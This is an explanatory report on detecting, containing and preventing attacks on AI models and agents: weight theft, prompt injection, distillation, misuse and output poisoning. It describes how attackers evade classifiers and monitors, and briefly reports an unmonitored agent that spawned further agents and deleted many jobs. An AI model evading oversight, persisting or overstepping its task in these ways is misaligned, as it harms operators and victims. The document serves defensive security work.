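| 85 kilobits per second | 3 years | 68 days | 11 days |

These are worst cases, because developers often serve models in a form already two to four times smaller than the original, which a thief can't compress as much further. Still, a security team that relies on nine days of protection might have only 14 hours.

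Brown and colleagues calculate a theft's probability of success from how long the copying takes. If the defenders have a fixed chance *q* of catching the thief each day, a theft lasting *t* days succeeds with probability (1 − q)^t. With a 5% daily chance of detection, a 100-day theft succeeds 0.6% of the time. Compressing the weights sixteenfold shortens the theft to just over six days and raises its chance of success to 73% with the same monitoring.

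Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that uses outbound limits. In May 2025, its *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" and systems that can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. The company expected to lower the limits over time until it was very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, which implies that the limits weren't yet low enough. It didn't give a figure for the rate. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and its August edition also mention the controls, and the February report describes the weights as "multi-terabyte".

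There is less evidence about other developers. OpenAI keeps internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves internet access, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, but this doesn't limit the transfer rate once access is open. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends detecting or preventing exfiltration where applications connect to a model. It also suggests rate limits if attackers can reconstruct models through ordinary queries. It presents both as proposals and does not say that the company uses them.

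A limit on the outbound data rate can serve either detection or prevention, depending on how low it is. At 10 megabits per second, it slows the theft, but somebody still has to notice it. Mandiant's median dwell time in 2025 was 14 days, so a typical victim in its sample would have noticed too late. At 85 kilobits per second, an uncompressed copy would take three years to send, so the limit is itself a barrier to theft.

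The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to protect models from the most capable states, calls for hardware to enforce such a cap so that it holds "even if attempts go undetected". According to the draft, this works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. At 85 kilobits per second, less than a gigabyte can leave each day, about a thousandth of the post's estimate for OpenAI's text. A laboratory could run an internal research model under that cap, but not a popular chatbot.

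### Ten chances to notice

Advocates of detection argue that an intruder, once inside, has to go unnoticed at every step, while the defender needs to catch only one. This reverses the familiar complaint that defenders must succeed every time and an attacker only once. Bianco, in *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security*, calls the intruder's position the "Attacker's Dilemma" and holds that opportunities for detection exist at every stage.

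If an intrusion takes ten steps and defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each one, the chance that they miss all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so they catch about 89% of intruders. But some of those detections may come too late. If the data leaves at step seven, defenders have only six chances to notice the intruder before the theft, and about 26% of intruders reach that step unnoticed.

The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that an intruder who evades one monitor is no more likely to evade the next. In practice, monitors often share a log source, a configuration file or a supplier. Suppose that 30% of intruders take a route that no monitor covers. If the average chance of detection is still 20% per step, the other 70% of intruders must each face a chance of about 29% per step. Very few of them would get through ten steps undetected, but together with the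 30% on the uncovered route, they bring the share of unseen intrusions to 32%, three times as many as before. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot cannot bring that figure below 30%.

Anthropic had such a blind spot for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, when all traffic from the vendors who supply human feedback on its models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. According to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of what they would have flagged. Anthropic therefore lost both the prevention and the means of noticing its absence. About 50,000 people had access during that time and exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. When Anthropic searched the transcripts it had kept, it found no evidence of worrying misuse.

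The same summary describes an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor automatically monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent started other agents that were also unmonitored. People found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The number of steps gave the defenders no advantage because the same monitoring gap applied to every step.

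Brown and colleagues' formula for weight theft has the same weakness. A thief who has gone unnoticed for 50 days has probably found a route that the defenders don't watch, so the chance of detection on day 51 is likely to be lower than on day one. If half of all thieves know such a route, at least half succeed, even if the data leaves very slowly.

The remedy is to use monitors that fail for different reasons. Thiergart and colleagues apply this principle to encryption between sites by requiring two devices in series from different suppliers. Diversity also adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes, according to the NIST guidance they build on. For detection, a useful second monitor might be a byte counter on the network cable, independent of the server's logs. An intruder who controls the server can falsify its logs, but the counter still registers the bytes that pass through the cable.

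### Attackers faster than analysts

The argument so far assumes that D + R can be short enough to matter. Bianco's main argument is that this no longer holds where people do the detecting and responding. If an attack goes from entry to theft in minutes, human analysts are too slow to stop it. Kramarz (2026), in *One breach, please, and make no mistakes*, estimates that a group of cooperating agents can do in hours what used to take a team of professional testers months. Bianco and Kramarz both work for Cisco Talos, which sells incident-response services, but this objection is harder to dismiss as marketing because it counts against part of what their industry has sold for years.

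Some attackers can also respond automatically when a defender finds them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* describes GTG-20006, a Russian espionage actor whose AI-assisted workflow rebuilt and redeployed its tools whenever security products detected them. If a defence relies on blocking known tools, each detection then delays the attacker less than the one before. In the operations the report describes, people still set the targets and reviewed what was stolen, which slowed the attacks somewhat.

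The most direct way to respond faster is to automate the response. If an attack needs 30 minutes and the system detects it in ten, an analyst who takes another hour to act will be too late, whereas software that revokes the intruder's access in one minute will stop the attack at minute 11. Bianco recommends that organisations authorise such actions beforehand and have people supervise and override them instead of approving each one. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind and halts a flagged process unless its teams can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. With automation, some false alarms will stop legitimate work.

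A defender can also use deception, planting fake credentials and decoy services that no legitimate user would touch. Bianco expects AI agents to trigger these sooner than people would, because agents search thoroughly and lack the intuition that makes a human suspicious. Decoys can also lengthen P by keeping an intruder busy. Cyber Defense Magazine gives the example of a company that needs 12 minutes to detect an intruder and uses worthless data to occupy them for longer than that. Bianco's argument is plausible, but it may not hold for long, because attackers can instruct agents to look for decoys.

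A fast agent also takes more actions that monitors could notice. If each of the VAULT PANDA agent's 1,100 commands independently had just a 0.2% chance of raising an alarm, only 11% of such runs would go undetected, the same share as for a ten-step attack with a 20% chance of detection at each step. Kramarz agrees that today's agent attacks are easy to notice, and cites one on the software registry RubyGems that alerted its maintainers within days. However, he considers this a property of the current generation and expects attacks to become harder to notice once attackers train or prompt their agents to stay hidden.

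The strongest reply to the objection that attackers can outpace defenders is to accept it and limit what an intruder can reach. Dividing a network into small segments and applying least privilege limit the damage even when nobody reacts in time. A cap on outbound bandwidth does too, because even an agent that thinks a thousand times faster than a person can't send data faster than the cap allows. These measures belong to the assume-breach approach, but they work by preventing the intruder's next step. Faster attackers therefore strengthen the case for prevention inside the perimeter at least as much as the case for faster detection.

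### The case for secure design

A barrier that removes a whole class of attack works however fast the attack is, and doesn't require anyone to notice it. This matters most for losses that can't be reversed, and stolen weights are the clearest example in AI. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. They want a network with no outside connections, a separate enclave for the weights that runs only approved code, and the bandwidth cap as a last barrier. They also include monitoring and response, but they don't want the safety of the weights to depend on either.

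Design on this scale is slow and expensive. The draft concentrates on work that organisations must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips, and aims to make its highest level of protection achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its rules might make training one model across several sites infeasible. Anthropic's August risk report acknowledges that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can currently withstand state attackers with previously unknown exploits. It also predicts that the incentive to steal weights will grow as developers close easier ways of copying a model. Until better barriers exist, developers have to detect some of the attacks they can't prevent.

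Some attacks may have no reliable barrier. Thiergart and colleagues require organisations to screen all outside data for planted content, but they consider the best available methods insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. An organisation also needs detection to find out whether its barriers are still working, as the eleven months without classifiers show.

Most operators can use the loss model to decide where to spend first. Where damage accumulates gradually and backups can repair it, as with altered orders or a misused account, faster detection is usually the better investment once inexpensive preventive steps are in place. Where one action causes most of the loss, operators should first spend on blocking or slowing that action. Rate limits show why the two kinds of spending often work best together. If copying takes eight minutes, a one-hour response comes too late. A rate limit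 that extends copying to nine days leaves time to respond, but this helps little if nobody looks at the traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore recommends both outbound limits and an established incident-response process.

### Where "AI Security Priorities" places incident response

The most systematic attempt to rank these investments is a field-wide agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, led by researchers at the security company Irregular and at RAND. Fourteen experts rated the importance of proposed projects at a workshop, and seven others estimated the effort that each would need. The researchers then counted existing work on each project and calculated:

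cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Incident-response frameworks and playbooks rank third on the published list of cost-effective priorities. Their raw score of 1.00 was the fourth highest, but the researchers left a higher-scoring project off that list because it also appeared among the most important ones. For importance, incident response scored 11.50, the second lowest of the 20 projects with published scores. Two preventive engineering projects scored much higher. Confidential computing, which protects weights and data inside secure hardware while a system uses them, scored 42.73, and a tamper-proof module to hold weights scored 35.54.

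Incident response ranks high because the experts thought it needed relatively little effort and the researchers found relatively little existing work on it. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which is 11.5 for incident response and about 2,000 for confidential computing. The experts considered confidential computing nearly four times as important, but by the cost-effectiveness measure, one more project on it would achieve far less for the effort.

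Gekker and colleagues write that existing procedures cover familiar incidents such as data leaks, but provide no clear way to detect and remedy model theft, tampering or misaligned behaviour. They propose exercises that simulate these events, better investigation tools, and playbooks that specify who may revoke access or restore an earlier version of a model.

The scores are rough. The researchers converted ratings of 1 to 5 into values of −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one of the 14 experts changing a 4 to a 5 would raise a project's average by more than six points, which is over half of incident response's score. Irregular also sells some of the services that the agenda recommends. The paper discloses this conflict, and RAND asked independent reviewers to examine it.

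The low importance score was also for a narrow project, the development of "AI-specific incident response recommendations", which is much smaller in scope than the ability to detect and stop an attack. The experts gave the second-highest score of all, 46.75, to sharing threat intelligence with AI laboratories, which can use it both to block attackers and to recognise them once they are inside.

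## How are attacks on deployed models and agents noticed?

Attacks on deployed models often consist of requests that look ordinary individually. Defenders notice them by comparing an agent's actions with the task its user set, or by comparing many requests with one another. In published tests, the better methods catch most attacks, and sometimes all of them. False alarms are the harder problem. Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than a security team can handle.

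### What the system records

Ordinary monitoring software records files, programs and network connections. When an agent writes a file, this software logs the write, but not the prompt that led to it. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, make this point in their paper on the system that the ride-hailing company Uber uses to monitor its AI agents. To reconstruct what an agent did and why, an operator needs further telemetry:

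| Record | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | What the user asked for, and whether many accounts ask the same thing | Instructions that reach the model by another route |
| Retrieved documents | Planted instructions or false facts, and where they came from | Whether the model acted on them |
| Outputs | Leaked secrets and changed answers | What caused the change |
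| Tool calls | What the agent did, in what order and with what result | Whether the user wanted it |
| Credentials used | Which identity acted, and from where | Whether the owner or a thief was using it |
| Network traffic | How much data left, and for what destination | The content, if the sender encrypted it |

The records are most useful in combination. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise a ticket from a work-tracking system. The agent then reads the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and sends a web request. A developer's agent may have good reasons to do either of these things, but neither helps it summarise a ticket.

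Uber's sensor collects prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results from the files that coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code keep on employees' computers. It also lists installed packages, which can help responders find malicious ones. Uber keeps the records for 13 months, just long enough to cover an average BRICKSTORM intrusion. The logs are themselves an attractive target, so Uber removes secrets where it can and lets only security staff read them.

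An operator could instead route all of an agent's traffic through a gateway and record it there. Li and colleagues consider this easier to build, but a gateway misses what happens on the employee's own machine.

Providers cannot search some conversations later, because some customers use models under terms that forbid the provider to keep their data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report that described GTG-20006, lists abuse of these terms among the ways state-linked researchers evaded Anthropic's controls. For advanced biology, Anthropic now considers data retention necessary for safe access.

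### From a log entry to an analyst

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) distinguishes two ways to search such records. Signature detection looks for behaviour already described as hostile, such as a known malicious command. It catches familiar attacks quickly but tends to miss new ones. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a particular user or machine, so it can find new attacks, but it also flags harmless changes in behaviour.

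Anomaly detection needs a baseline, a description of normal activity. The retailer from the earlier example could record four weeks of its support agent's sessions and find that 99.9% read fewer than 20 orders. An alert at 20 orders would have caught the thief who paged through the whole database. With 10,000 sessions a day, it would also flag about ten harmless ones daily. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) suggests baselines for an agent's traffic patterns, decision time, and use of computing resources.

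A baseline includes any attack that was under way when it was measured. If an intruder was already reading 500 orders a night during those four weeks, the software will treat this as normal. An organisation that assumes breach should therefore check its baseline against what the agent's job requires, as well as what the agent has been doing.

Correlation links signals that mean little separately. The three warning signs in the retailer's case might be in three different logs, but every entry carries the same key, so software can combine them into one alert. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes monitoring agents that, after a first detection, extend the search to related users, machines and network flows, and retrieve more logs.

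The software then ranks the alerts, closes those it can explain and puts the rest, with their linked records, in a queue for an analyst. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, leads also come from the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources.

### Prompt injection against agents

A prompt injection shows up as a mismatch between what the user asked for and what the agent did. Uber's Agentic Detection and Response system (ADR) uses two language models to look for this mismatch. GPT-4o screens every session and closes the clearly harmless ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 investigates the rest. Claude can read the source code of the tools the agent called, look up known attack techniques and check company policy. Hugging Face also used language models to triage alerts in July 2026.

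Before deployment, a separate program generates variants of known attacks and runs them in an isolated environment. It adds the most effective ones to the second model's reference material.

Li and colleagues tested ADR on two sets of tasks. The first, ADR-Bench, covers 17 attack techniques, and they built it from Uber's experience, published incidents and earlier tests. The second, AgentDojo, is a public test of prompt injection alone.

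| Test | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ADR-Bench | 28 of 42 (67%) | 0 of 260 harmless tasks |
| AgentDojo | 38 of 38 (100%) | 3 of 55 harmless tasks |

The best of three rival detectors found 17 of the 42 attacks in ADR-Bench and raised 34 false alarms. ADR did worst on permission abuse, catching one attack in five. In these attacks, the agent misuses access it legitimately holds, much like the procurement agent in the Australian-led guidance.

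Both tests use fixed attacks, but adaptive attackers reduce a detector's performance. Even when attackers don't adapt, results on familiar attacks may not carry over to new ones. Axelsson describes a US military evaluation in which detection rates fell sharply on attacks the detectors' designers had not seen.

ADR's lack of false alarms on ADR-Bench is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a detector that wrongly flags 1.1% of harmless tasks would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 260. At the time of the paper, ADR processed more than 10,000 sessions a day on over 7,200 computers. In their conference slides, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) put Uber's 2026 volume at more than 200,000 sessions a day. At that volume, a 1.1% rate would mean about 2,200 false alarms a day.

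Results from live use are worse than those on the benchmark. Of the alerts that reached Uber's analysts, 34% were real, and another 17% were real but harmless, mostly from the company's own security testers. The other 49% were false, largely because of complicated sessions such as the analysis of a large codebase. Li and colleagues don't report the total number of alerts, and nobody knows how many attacks the system missed.

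Uber could catch more attacks by skipping the first model and sending every session straight to the second. When Li and colleagues did this with the 260 tasks in ADR-Bench, the detection rate rose from 67% to about 80%, but the system raised two false alarms and the cost per task rose from 2.4 to 3.1 cents. At 200,000 sessions a day, the extra computing would cost about $1,400 a day. If that rate of false alarms held, there would be about 1,500 a day, and the analysts' time would cost far more than the extra computing.

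ADR is also slow to detect attacks because its sensor collects data only once an hour, although an investigation takes seconds. An agent as fast as VAULT PANDA's could finish before the sensor sent anything. Uber found hundreds of passwords and keys that employees had accidentally shared outside its network, but they had often leaked before an alert appeared.

The company therefore added a simple check that scans prompts for credentials before the prompts leave the computer. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real. This preventive check works because keys have a recognisable format. According to Li and colleagues, such simple checks fail when recognising an attack requires judging what a tool does or why an agent called it.

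### Bulk querying to copy a model

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it on their own models. When an outsider does it without permission, the developer can notice it from a large volume of similar requests concentrated on a few valuable skills.

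According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), investigators look for repeated prompt structures, synchronised timing, and payment methods or internet addresses that several accounts share. A single request for a careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts stand out. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. It detected the largest campaign, by MiniMax, before that company had released the model it was training.

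Some campaigns are easier to spot. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google's systems detected the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, show how to find such traffic without any examples of attacks. They convert each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then compare 1,500 incoming queries with samples of past harmless traffic, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

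MMD² = average similarity within the new queries + average similarity within the old ones − 2 × average similarity between new and old

If both sets contain the same mix of topics, the terms roughly cancel. If the new set is mostly many variations on a few themes, its queries resemble one another more than they resemble the old ones, and the score rises. Liu and colleagues set the threshold by comparing harmless samples with each other 1,000 times and taking the score that 95% of the comparisons stayed below.

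The detector caught every window made up entirely of attack queries, and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless windows. Six older methods, adapted to the same test, wrongly flagged between 7% and 17%. A service with 1.5 million queries a day would fill 1,000 windows and get about three false alarms, few enough for one analyst to check. But the harmless queries came mostly from research datasets, such as film reviews and reading-comprehension questions. Real traffic is more varied and changes from week to week, so false alarms would probably be more common.

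The detector is known to perform worse when attack queries are diluted with other traffic. When they made up 10% of a window, it caught 94% of such windows, but at 5% it caught only 59%. Real campaigns are already diluted, because the proxy services that resell access mix distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Monitoring each account separately doesn't solve this. At its peak, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 860 per account. At that rate, an account would have needed almost two days to fill a single window.

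Anthropic therefore tries to link accounts to the organisation behind them before it acts. Bans still had a limited effect on Alibaba, because when Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, about 50 days' worth at the peak rate. Late detection is more useful here than for stolen weights, since each batch of answers adds only a little to the copy. But a campaign that gets 151 million answers has probably obtained much of what it wanted.

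### Misuse through customer accounts

A customer can also use a model to attack somebody else. The provider then has logs that the victim lacks, which it can use to investigate and respond. In the best-documented case, Anthropic detected an espionage operation in mid-September 2025 that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. In November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

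The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions. It estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved steps such as using stolen passwords.

The operators posed as employees of security firms testing defences. A separate program split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type them.

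Anthropic's discovery gave victims a warning they might not otherwise have had, but it came after some of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic doesn't say when the operation began, so outsiders can't calculate its dwell time. In one example from the report, Claude needed two to six hours to log in to a database, extract its contents and sort them by value. An account that stayed open for all ten days could have finished 40 such jobs, even at six hours each. Anthropic doesn't say when it banned each account. A team that closes some accounts before it has found the rest may alert the attacker.

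A ban also stops only the attacker's use of the model. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to victims' networks to other teams. Those teams would still have that access after the last account closed, and only the victims could remove them.

After the investigation, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. An account's history is therefore more informative than any single prompt.

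Some misuse cannot be seen in a conversation, even a long one. In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps and advertised the service as entirely human. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play product, and the conversations did not reveal that users were being deceived or charged. Investigators had to connect the accounts with the apps and their advertising.

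Stolen keys cause a similar difficulty, because the account's history belongs to a legitimate customer. Anthropic describes a criminal who used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider can compare new activity with the customer's usual activity, but a customer who has just launched a new product may look equally unusual. If Anthropic detects signs of abuse, such as resale of access, it can require proof of identity and ban accounts whose holders don't provide it.

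### Quiet corruption of outputs

An attacker may want to change certain answers while the system otherwise works normally. Suppose somebody adds a document with a false returns address to the retailer's retrieval store. The support agent still answers politely and calls no unusual tools, but some customers send their parcels to a thief. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe this kind of poisoning as silent corruption in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, and cite research in which a few planted documents were enough to steer a system's answers.

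The signal is a change in the agent's answers without an authorised change to the system. To detect it, the retailer can ask the agent a fixed set of questions every hour and compare the replies with ones a person has checked. It can also compare the system prompt with a stored copy and log which documents contributed to each answer. If a document nobody knew about last week now appears in a third of all replies about returns, it is worth investigating.

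Test questions are much better at detecting broad corruption of a model than narrow corruption. If an alteration affects 1% of possible questions, 200 randomly chosen ones have an 87% chance of revealing it. If it affects 0.1%, the chance drops to 18%. Test questions will almost certainly miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger. Choosing new questions each time improves the odds over many rounds, but somebody has to check the new answers.

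Legitimate updates cause false alarms because a new model may phrase every reply differently. The operator then has to record a new baseline, and if the update was corrupt, the corruption becomes part of that baseline.

ADR performed poorly against attacks on data or on an agent's reasoning, detecting five of nine. Nine attacks are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the result is clearly below ADR's average on AgentDojo. In practice, operators may first learn of such an attack when a customer asks why a parcel never arrived.

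### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a provider handles a million sessions a day, of which ten are malicious. Its detector has 99% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 99% of malicious sessions, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day:

- Malicious sessions produce 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 alerts.
- Harmless sessions produce 999,990 × 0.001 = 1,000 alerts.

About 1% of the alerts are real attacks (9.9 of about 1,010). If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, reviewing them all takes 168 hours, or a full eight-hour shift for 21 analysts.

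The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the share of sessions that are malicious (the base rate), *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate:

share of alerts that are real = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Ignoring *b* is known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the idea to computer security and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in a detector's usefulness. In the provider's case too, perfect sensitivity would leave the share of real alerts at 1%, while a tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate would raise it to 9%.

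In the journal version of his paper, Axelsson considers a small network with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. Even if every intrusion is detected, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about one in 100,000 before two-thirds of the alerts are real. At one in 1,000, only 2% are. He found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he used research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. It suggested that most people would lose trust in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. Nearly half of the alerts in Uber's live queue (49%) are false.

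A second check on each alert can change the result dramatically, provided that it is independent of the first. The table starts from the provider's 1,010 alerts:

| Second check | Real alerts left | False alerts left | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Independent but weak (90% sensitivity, 5% false alarms) | 8.9 | 50 | 15% |
| Independent and as good as the first | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
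| As good as the first, but a tenth of the false alerts always fool both | 9.8 | 101 | 9% |

Shared blind spots do as much harm among these checks as among monitors along an intruder's path. Two language models reading the same transcript may both mistake a security test for an attack, while calling the employee would probably settle the question. Each additional check also discards some real attacks, as the first stage of Uber's system did.

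*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Waiting for more evidence can be another check, but it lengthens dwell time. It therefore works better for slow distillation campaigns than for an agent that is deleting files.

Companies now report much better figures than the 1% in the example. Security Point Break (2026) describes a Microsoft agent that investigates security incidents. Across 150 organisations, 81% of its alerts about activity after a break-in were real (626 true and 147 false). For AI agents, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a set of notes on a talk by Salesforce's security staff, reports that the company reduces about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts. Even if all of those alerts were false, the false-alarm rate would be under 1.7 in 100,000, close to Axelsson's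 standard.

Neither figure shows how many attacks went undetected. A provider can always shorten its queue by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more attacks. Regular tests with planted attacks, like Uber's, are the only way to estimate how many it misses.

### Decoys

Legitimate users leave decoys alone, so decoy alerts avoid most of the base-rate problem. The retailer could leave a fake database key in its support agent's configuration file. The key opens an empty account, and any attempt to log in with it raises an alert. Suppose three of the provider's ten daily attackers try such a key, and a harmless program does so once. Three of the four alerts (75%) are then real, though the decoy misses the other seven attackers.

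Planted records work in a similar way. The retailer can add an order from a customer who doesn't exist and raise an alert when anyone opens it. If the record includes an email address that appears nowhere else, a message to that address shows that somebody copied the data, even if the theft left no trace in the logs. Putting a unique phrase in a confidential document helps detect leaks from a retrieval store, because software can search the model's answers and outbound traffic for that phrase.

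An alert from a decoy also helps with diagnosis. If someone uses a fake key that exists only in the support agent's configuration file, the responder knows that the intruder has read that file and that the real keys in it need to be revoked.

Decoys need more care around AI agents than around people. Backup programs and search indexes read everything, so the operator has to exclude them from the alert or accept some false alarms. Bianco expects a hostile agent to open a planted record, but a legitimate agent with a broad task may open one too. Alerting on the use of a fake key is therefore safer than alerting on reads of the file that contains it.

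A decoy also can't detect an attacker who never touches it. A customer who sends millions of questions to copy a model stays within the public service and has no reason to look for keys. Neither Li and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested decoys, so the case for them rests more on this arithmetic than on recent evidence. But a fake key takes almost no effort to plant, and its failures don't depend on the language models that read the transcripts, so it is a good candidate for an independent check.

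## How is a compromised model or agent contained?

Containing an AI system means taking away its ability to do further harm. A team can end one conversation, switch off the whole service, or do something in between. Broader shutdowns are more likely to work but disrupt more legitimate users, and the team often has to choose before it knows whether it is dealing with an intruder, a faulty agent or a false alarm.

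### From one session to the whole service

Suppose the retailer's support agent can look up orders, send emails and issue refunds. One night, monitoring software notices that refunds for 30 different orders have gone to the same bank card. The team has eight possible actions, roughly in order of how much they disrupt customers:

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves running | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
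| End the session | One conversation | The attacker's account, and anything the agent has saved or scheduled | One customer has to start again |
| Suspend the account | All use through that account | The attacker's other accounts and any stolen keys | A wrongly suspended customer loses access |
| Remove a tool | One kind of action, such as refunds | The agent's other tools, and a thief who has the payment key | Customers wait for a person to issue refunds |
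| Revoke credentials | New log-ins with those keys | Tokens that stay valid until they expire, and jobs already in a queue | Every program that shares the keys fails |
| Block outbound traffic | Data leaving, and contact with an outside attacker | Changes and deletions inside the network | Emails, payments and outside look-ups fail |
| Isolate the host | The machine's contact with other machines | The process itself, and copies elsewhere | Everything else on that machine goes offline |
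| Switch to another model | Faults in the original model's weights | Planted documents, hostile memory entries and stolen keys | Answers may get worse |
| Withdraw the service | Further harm through the service | Intruders elsewhere in the network | Nobody can use it |

The right containment step depends on what caused the refunds. If one customer's message contained a prompt injection, suspending that account may be enough. If the instruction is in a planted document about returns, every new session can pick it up, so ending individual sessions achieves little. Removing the refund tool works in both cases and still lets customers ask where their parcels are, so it is a good first step while the cause is unknown. If an attacker has the payment key and can issue refunds without the agent, removing the tool won't stop them, and the team has to revoke the key.

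Switching models helps only when the model itself is at fault. If a planted document compromised the agent, a replacement model would read the same document and might follow its instructions just as readily.

### What survives when the model stops

Stopping a model prevents it from giving new instructions but doesn't cancel earlier ones. Suppose an agent has queued 400 refunds of $50 each for 3:00, and the team stops it at 2:10. The payment software still sends out the $20,000 at 3:00, because it checks only that each job came from an authorised source. Software that keeps services available may also restart the agent, because it often treats a stopped process as a crash.

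A credential can also keep working after it is revoked. Some services check a token's signature and expiry time without checking whether the issuer has revoked it. A revoked token with 50 minutes left may then work until it expires, unless the team also blocks it at each service.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify attacks on agents partly by where they persist. An injected prompt lasts for a session, but the other types remain after the session ends. A poisoned document stays in the search index, and a misused tool can leave files in the agent's workspace. Attacks can also persist in access tokens, in the agent's memory, among connected agents, or in the channel that delivers software updates.

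Copies of an agent are harder to find than queued jobs. An agent may also have started other agents, as the one on Anthropic's computing cluster did. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to map and restrict the ways an agent could persist, especially channels through which it could copy its weights or run a model where nobody is monitoring. The Australian-led guidance of May 2026 recommends that operators compare the agents actually running with a registry of authorised agents. This would reveal a copy missing from the registry, but might not reveal one that used a registered agent's key.

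The team should pause the queue and revoke the credentials before it stops the model, or at the same time, so that any surviving copy can do much less.

### Preparing for a stop

Narrow permissions limit damage and make containment less disruptive. In the earlier theft, revoking the retailer's only key stopped the whole support agent. If refunds, emails and order look-ups each had their own key, the team could revoke only the refund key and leave the rest of the service running.

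Short-lived credentials limit the damage even if nobody revokes them. At the VAULT PANDA agent's pace of about 19 commands a minute, a thief with a 15-minute token could run some 285 commands before it expired, while a one-year key would set no practical limit. The agent's software normally renews its tokens automatically, so the team also needs a way to refuse renewal.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, limits on communication between agents, and a strict list of permitted network destinations behind a monitored gateway. With this separation, the team can isolate one agent's machine without taking down anything else, and can block traffic in one place, at the gateway. The controls for stopping an agent have to be outside its environment, because an agent with administrator rights over the software that restarts it could undo the stop.

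The three agencies also want operators to write a policy that matches defined scenarios with intended responses, and to build systems that enforce it automatically. They advise testing the controls with people and AI systems before relying on them. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) says the practices are especially for models that developers haven't yet deployed and models with reduced safeguards.

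A useful drill would order a shutdown and then count every action taken with the agent's keys in the next hour. If refunds still go out at 3:00, the retailer will have discovered the problem and lost only a few test payments. The team will also need a list of what to revoke. TechInformed reports that the May guidance tells operators to log changes to an agent's identity and privileges, and this log would show which keys the agent had acquired since the last inventory.

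### Saving evidence before wiping a machine

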